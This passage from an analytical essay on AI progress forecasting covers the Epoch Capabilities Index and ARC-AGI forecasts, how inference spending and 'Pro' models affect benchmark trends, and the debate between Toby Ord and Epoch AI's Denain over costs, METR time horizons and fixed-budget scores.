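where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ability of 130 and GPT-5 an ability of 150. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and an *α* of 0.21, so a model at 150 should score about 72% on it.

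According to Epoch AI, the best models' index scores have risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The expected ARC-AGI score rises from 20% to 80% over 13 index points, which takes about 11 months at the faster rate. On WeirdML, where scores rise more gradually with the index, the same increase requires 35 points, or two and a half years.

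This kind of forecast works only once a benchmark's difficulty is known. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. Adding ARC-AGI-3 might not have given much more warning, because its scores rose so sharply. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 are less than 3 points apart on the index (158.7 and 161.6), but they scored 0.43% and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Fitting the formula to those two models gives an *α* of about 1.6. At that value, the expected score would rise from 20% to 80% in less than two months of normal progress. This estimate is rough because the margin of error on each model's index score is about as large as the gap between the two scores.

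When GPT-6 Astra came out, general indexes didn't show a jump comparable to the one from 7.8% to 62.7%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task.

#### How the index treats cost

The ECI does not account for cost, so a score that costs $30 per task counts the same as an equal score that costs 4 cents. Epoch AI fits the formula to benchmark scores alone and makes no assumptions about computation. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different effort levels or providers, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

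OpenAI's "Pro" models show how this can affect the trend. They set five of the thirteen records since September 2024.

| Model | Index score | Pro version's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The Pro advantage seems to have grown, although all of these differences are within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro's 3-point advantage equals between two and three months of progress at 14 points a year. A buyer who can't afford Pro models would be about that far behind the trend.

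Pro models don't explain most of the trend. The record rose by 15.6 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or by 13.7 points a year if the endpoint is the ordinary GPT-5.5. But ordinary models can also use more computation at their highest effort levels, and the index doesn't report how much.

Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record model of 165.2 to 175.0. This forecasts the best performance regardless of price. The interval also assumes that the straight line continues, so it doesn't allow for another change of pace like the one in 2024.

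### Whether companies are buying progress with more computation

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains have come largely from spending more on each answer. If this is right, the best scores are a poor guide to what people will soon be able to use, because a company pays for training once but pays for reasoning tokens every time someone asks a question.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the model he assumed Anthropic had built it from, often called Sonnet 3.6. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them to estimate how well it would do with as few tokens as the older model used. He credited any improvement over the older model at that point to reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason by rewarding good answers, and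 the rest to writing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much.

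This is good evidence that the first reasoning models made answers more expensive, but it comes from one pair of models. The percentages also describe what the customer pays for rather than what caused the improvement. Sonnet 3.7 learned to use long reasoning through training, as Ord accepts, and the older model would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens. He also notes that comparing one generation of reasoning models with the next would be more important, but outsiders can't easily separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other improvements.

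In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. His main estimate comes from two charts OpenAI published for its o1 model. On AIME, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from training was roughly half as large, matching the gain from computation per answer would take about 10,000 times as much training. Ord expects this to slow progress and make it depend more on spending per answer.

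#### Denain's reply

In a February 2026 reply, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks can be expensive at first, but he doubts that they stay expensive. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models learn from the output of larger ones, models reason more concisely and hardware improves.

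Denain's example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it at high effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about 3-fold. At that rate, the cost would fall about 5-fold in a year, which is at the low end of Denain's range.

Denain also thinks the 10,000-fold estimate relies on too little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes of its charts, and in one experiment a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks. The experiment shows that returns can change a lot with the method, but it used much less computation than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that Ord's estimate is wrong for leading models.

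Denain's cost argument has weak points, some of which he mentions. There may be a minimum size below which a model can't do general work well, however it is trained. Models that learn from larger ones can also do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the price of useful work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

### Time horizons and hourly cost

METR's time horizons have been a common basis for forecasts, because the length of task that the best models can complete has grown exponentially. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asks whether the cost has been growing even faster. He divides the amount spent on a task by the model's 50% time horizon to get an hourly cost. If *B* is the spending per task and *T* is the time horizon at that level of spending, then

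$$\text{hourly cost}=\frac{B}{T}$$

At first, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where spending and the horizon grow at the same rate. After that, the horizon grows more slowly than spending. Ord puts the saturation point where a 10% increase in spending adds only 1% to the horizon, so the hourly cost rises by about 9%.

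Using a METR chart, Ord estimated that at the task length where each model's hourly cost was lowest, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The models were much more expensive near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost rose about 25-fold for a task less than three times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

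Models with longer horizons generally had higher hourly costs, which Ord calls "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially. He expects real use of AI agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord's estimates of hourly cost are probably too high. He notes that METR seems to have estimated o3's and GPT-5's costs from the price of o1, a more expensive model. His method also divides a spending limit by the horizon, but an agent may finish a two-hour task for far less than the limit. The rest of the money helps only on longer tasks, where success can raise the horizon because METR calculates it from tasks of many lengths. The hourly cost therefore includes money that a typical two-hour task doesn't need.

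#### How long the best performance would stay unaffordable

Even if Ord's figures are right, falling prices could make the delay short. The affordability formula gives about 8 months for $350 an hour to fall to $120 if prices drop 5-fold a year, and less than 6 months if they drop 10-fold.

The delay would grow, however, if each new generation of models started at a higher price relative to a person. Suppose that ratio rises by a factor of *g* each year. The time it takes for a new ability to become affordable then increases each year by

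$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln r}$$

If *g* is 3 and *r* is 10, this is about half a year. Abilities that appear one year apart would become affordable about a year and a half apart, so progress in affordable abilities would be about two-thirds as fast as the headline trend. Practical use could therefore fall further behind, as Ord argues, even if no particular ability stays expensive for long, as Denain argues.

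The value of *g* therefore matters a lot, but it can't be calculated from total cost per task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why. If one model does a one-hour task for $6 and its successor does a four-hour task for $24, the cost per task has quadrupled. A person paid $120 an hour would also cost four times as much for the longer task, so both models cost 5% of the human price. Companies could repeat this kind of progress many times without making AI less competitive, but they couldn't keep raising the cost from 5% to 20% to 80% of the human price.

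Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data. METR could test this claim by comparing the cost of each successful run with what a person would have charged for the same task.

### What scores at a fixed budget show

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to hold the cost of running the benchmark constant and see how fast scores improve. Gundlach and colleagues did this statistically for GPQA Diamond and found that performance improved about half as fast as in the overall trend. Roughly half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending, which supports a moderate version of Ord's argument. The effect was particularly strong on GPQA Diamond, so half is probably too high for some other benchmarks.

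The cost of having people do the tasks in a fixed benchmark doesn't change, so if models become more expensive to run on it, their cost relative to people also rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-setting models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, which suggests that *g* was well above 1 on the benchmarks they studied.

The ARC results fit Ord's account less well. At about 50 cents per task, the ARC-AGI-1 score rose from 75% with Gemini 3 Pro to 98% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in three months. At about $1.90 per task, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 52.9% with GPT-5.2 to 85.0% with GPT-5.5 in less than five months. Higher spending can't explain either gain, but practice on similar puzzles might explain part of both.

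In AISI's cyber tests, time horizons grew even at the smaller token budget, but they grew faster at the larger one.

METR or AISI could get a clearer answer by testing each new model with budgets of 1%, 10% and 100% of what a person would charge for the task. If the time horizon at 10% grows as fast as it does without a limit, Ord's concern about METR's trend is probably wrong. If it grows much more slowly, forecasts of practical use should follow the slower trend. Epoch AI could similarly fit the ECI only to scores below a fixed cost per task, but many benchmarks don't publish the cost data needed to do this.

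Test results should also include the computation used, where possible. A dollar buys more computation each year, so a model could score higher on the same budget while using more computation per answer. Buyers would still benefit, but progress would depend partly on computation continuing to get cheaper.
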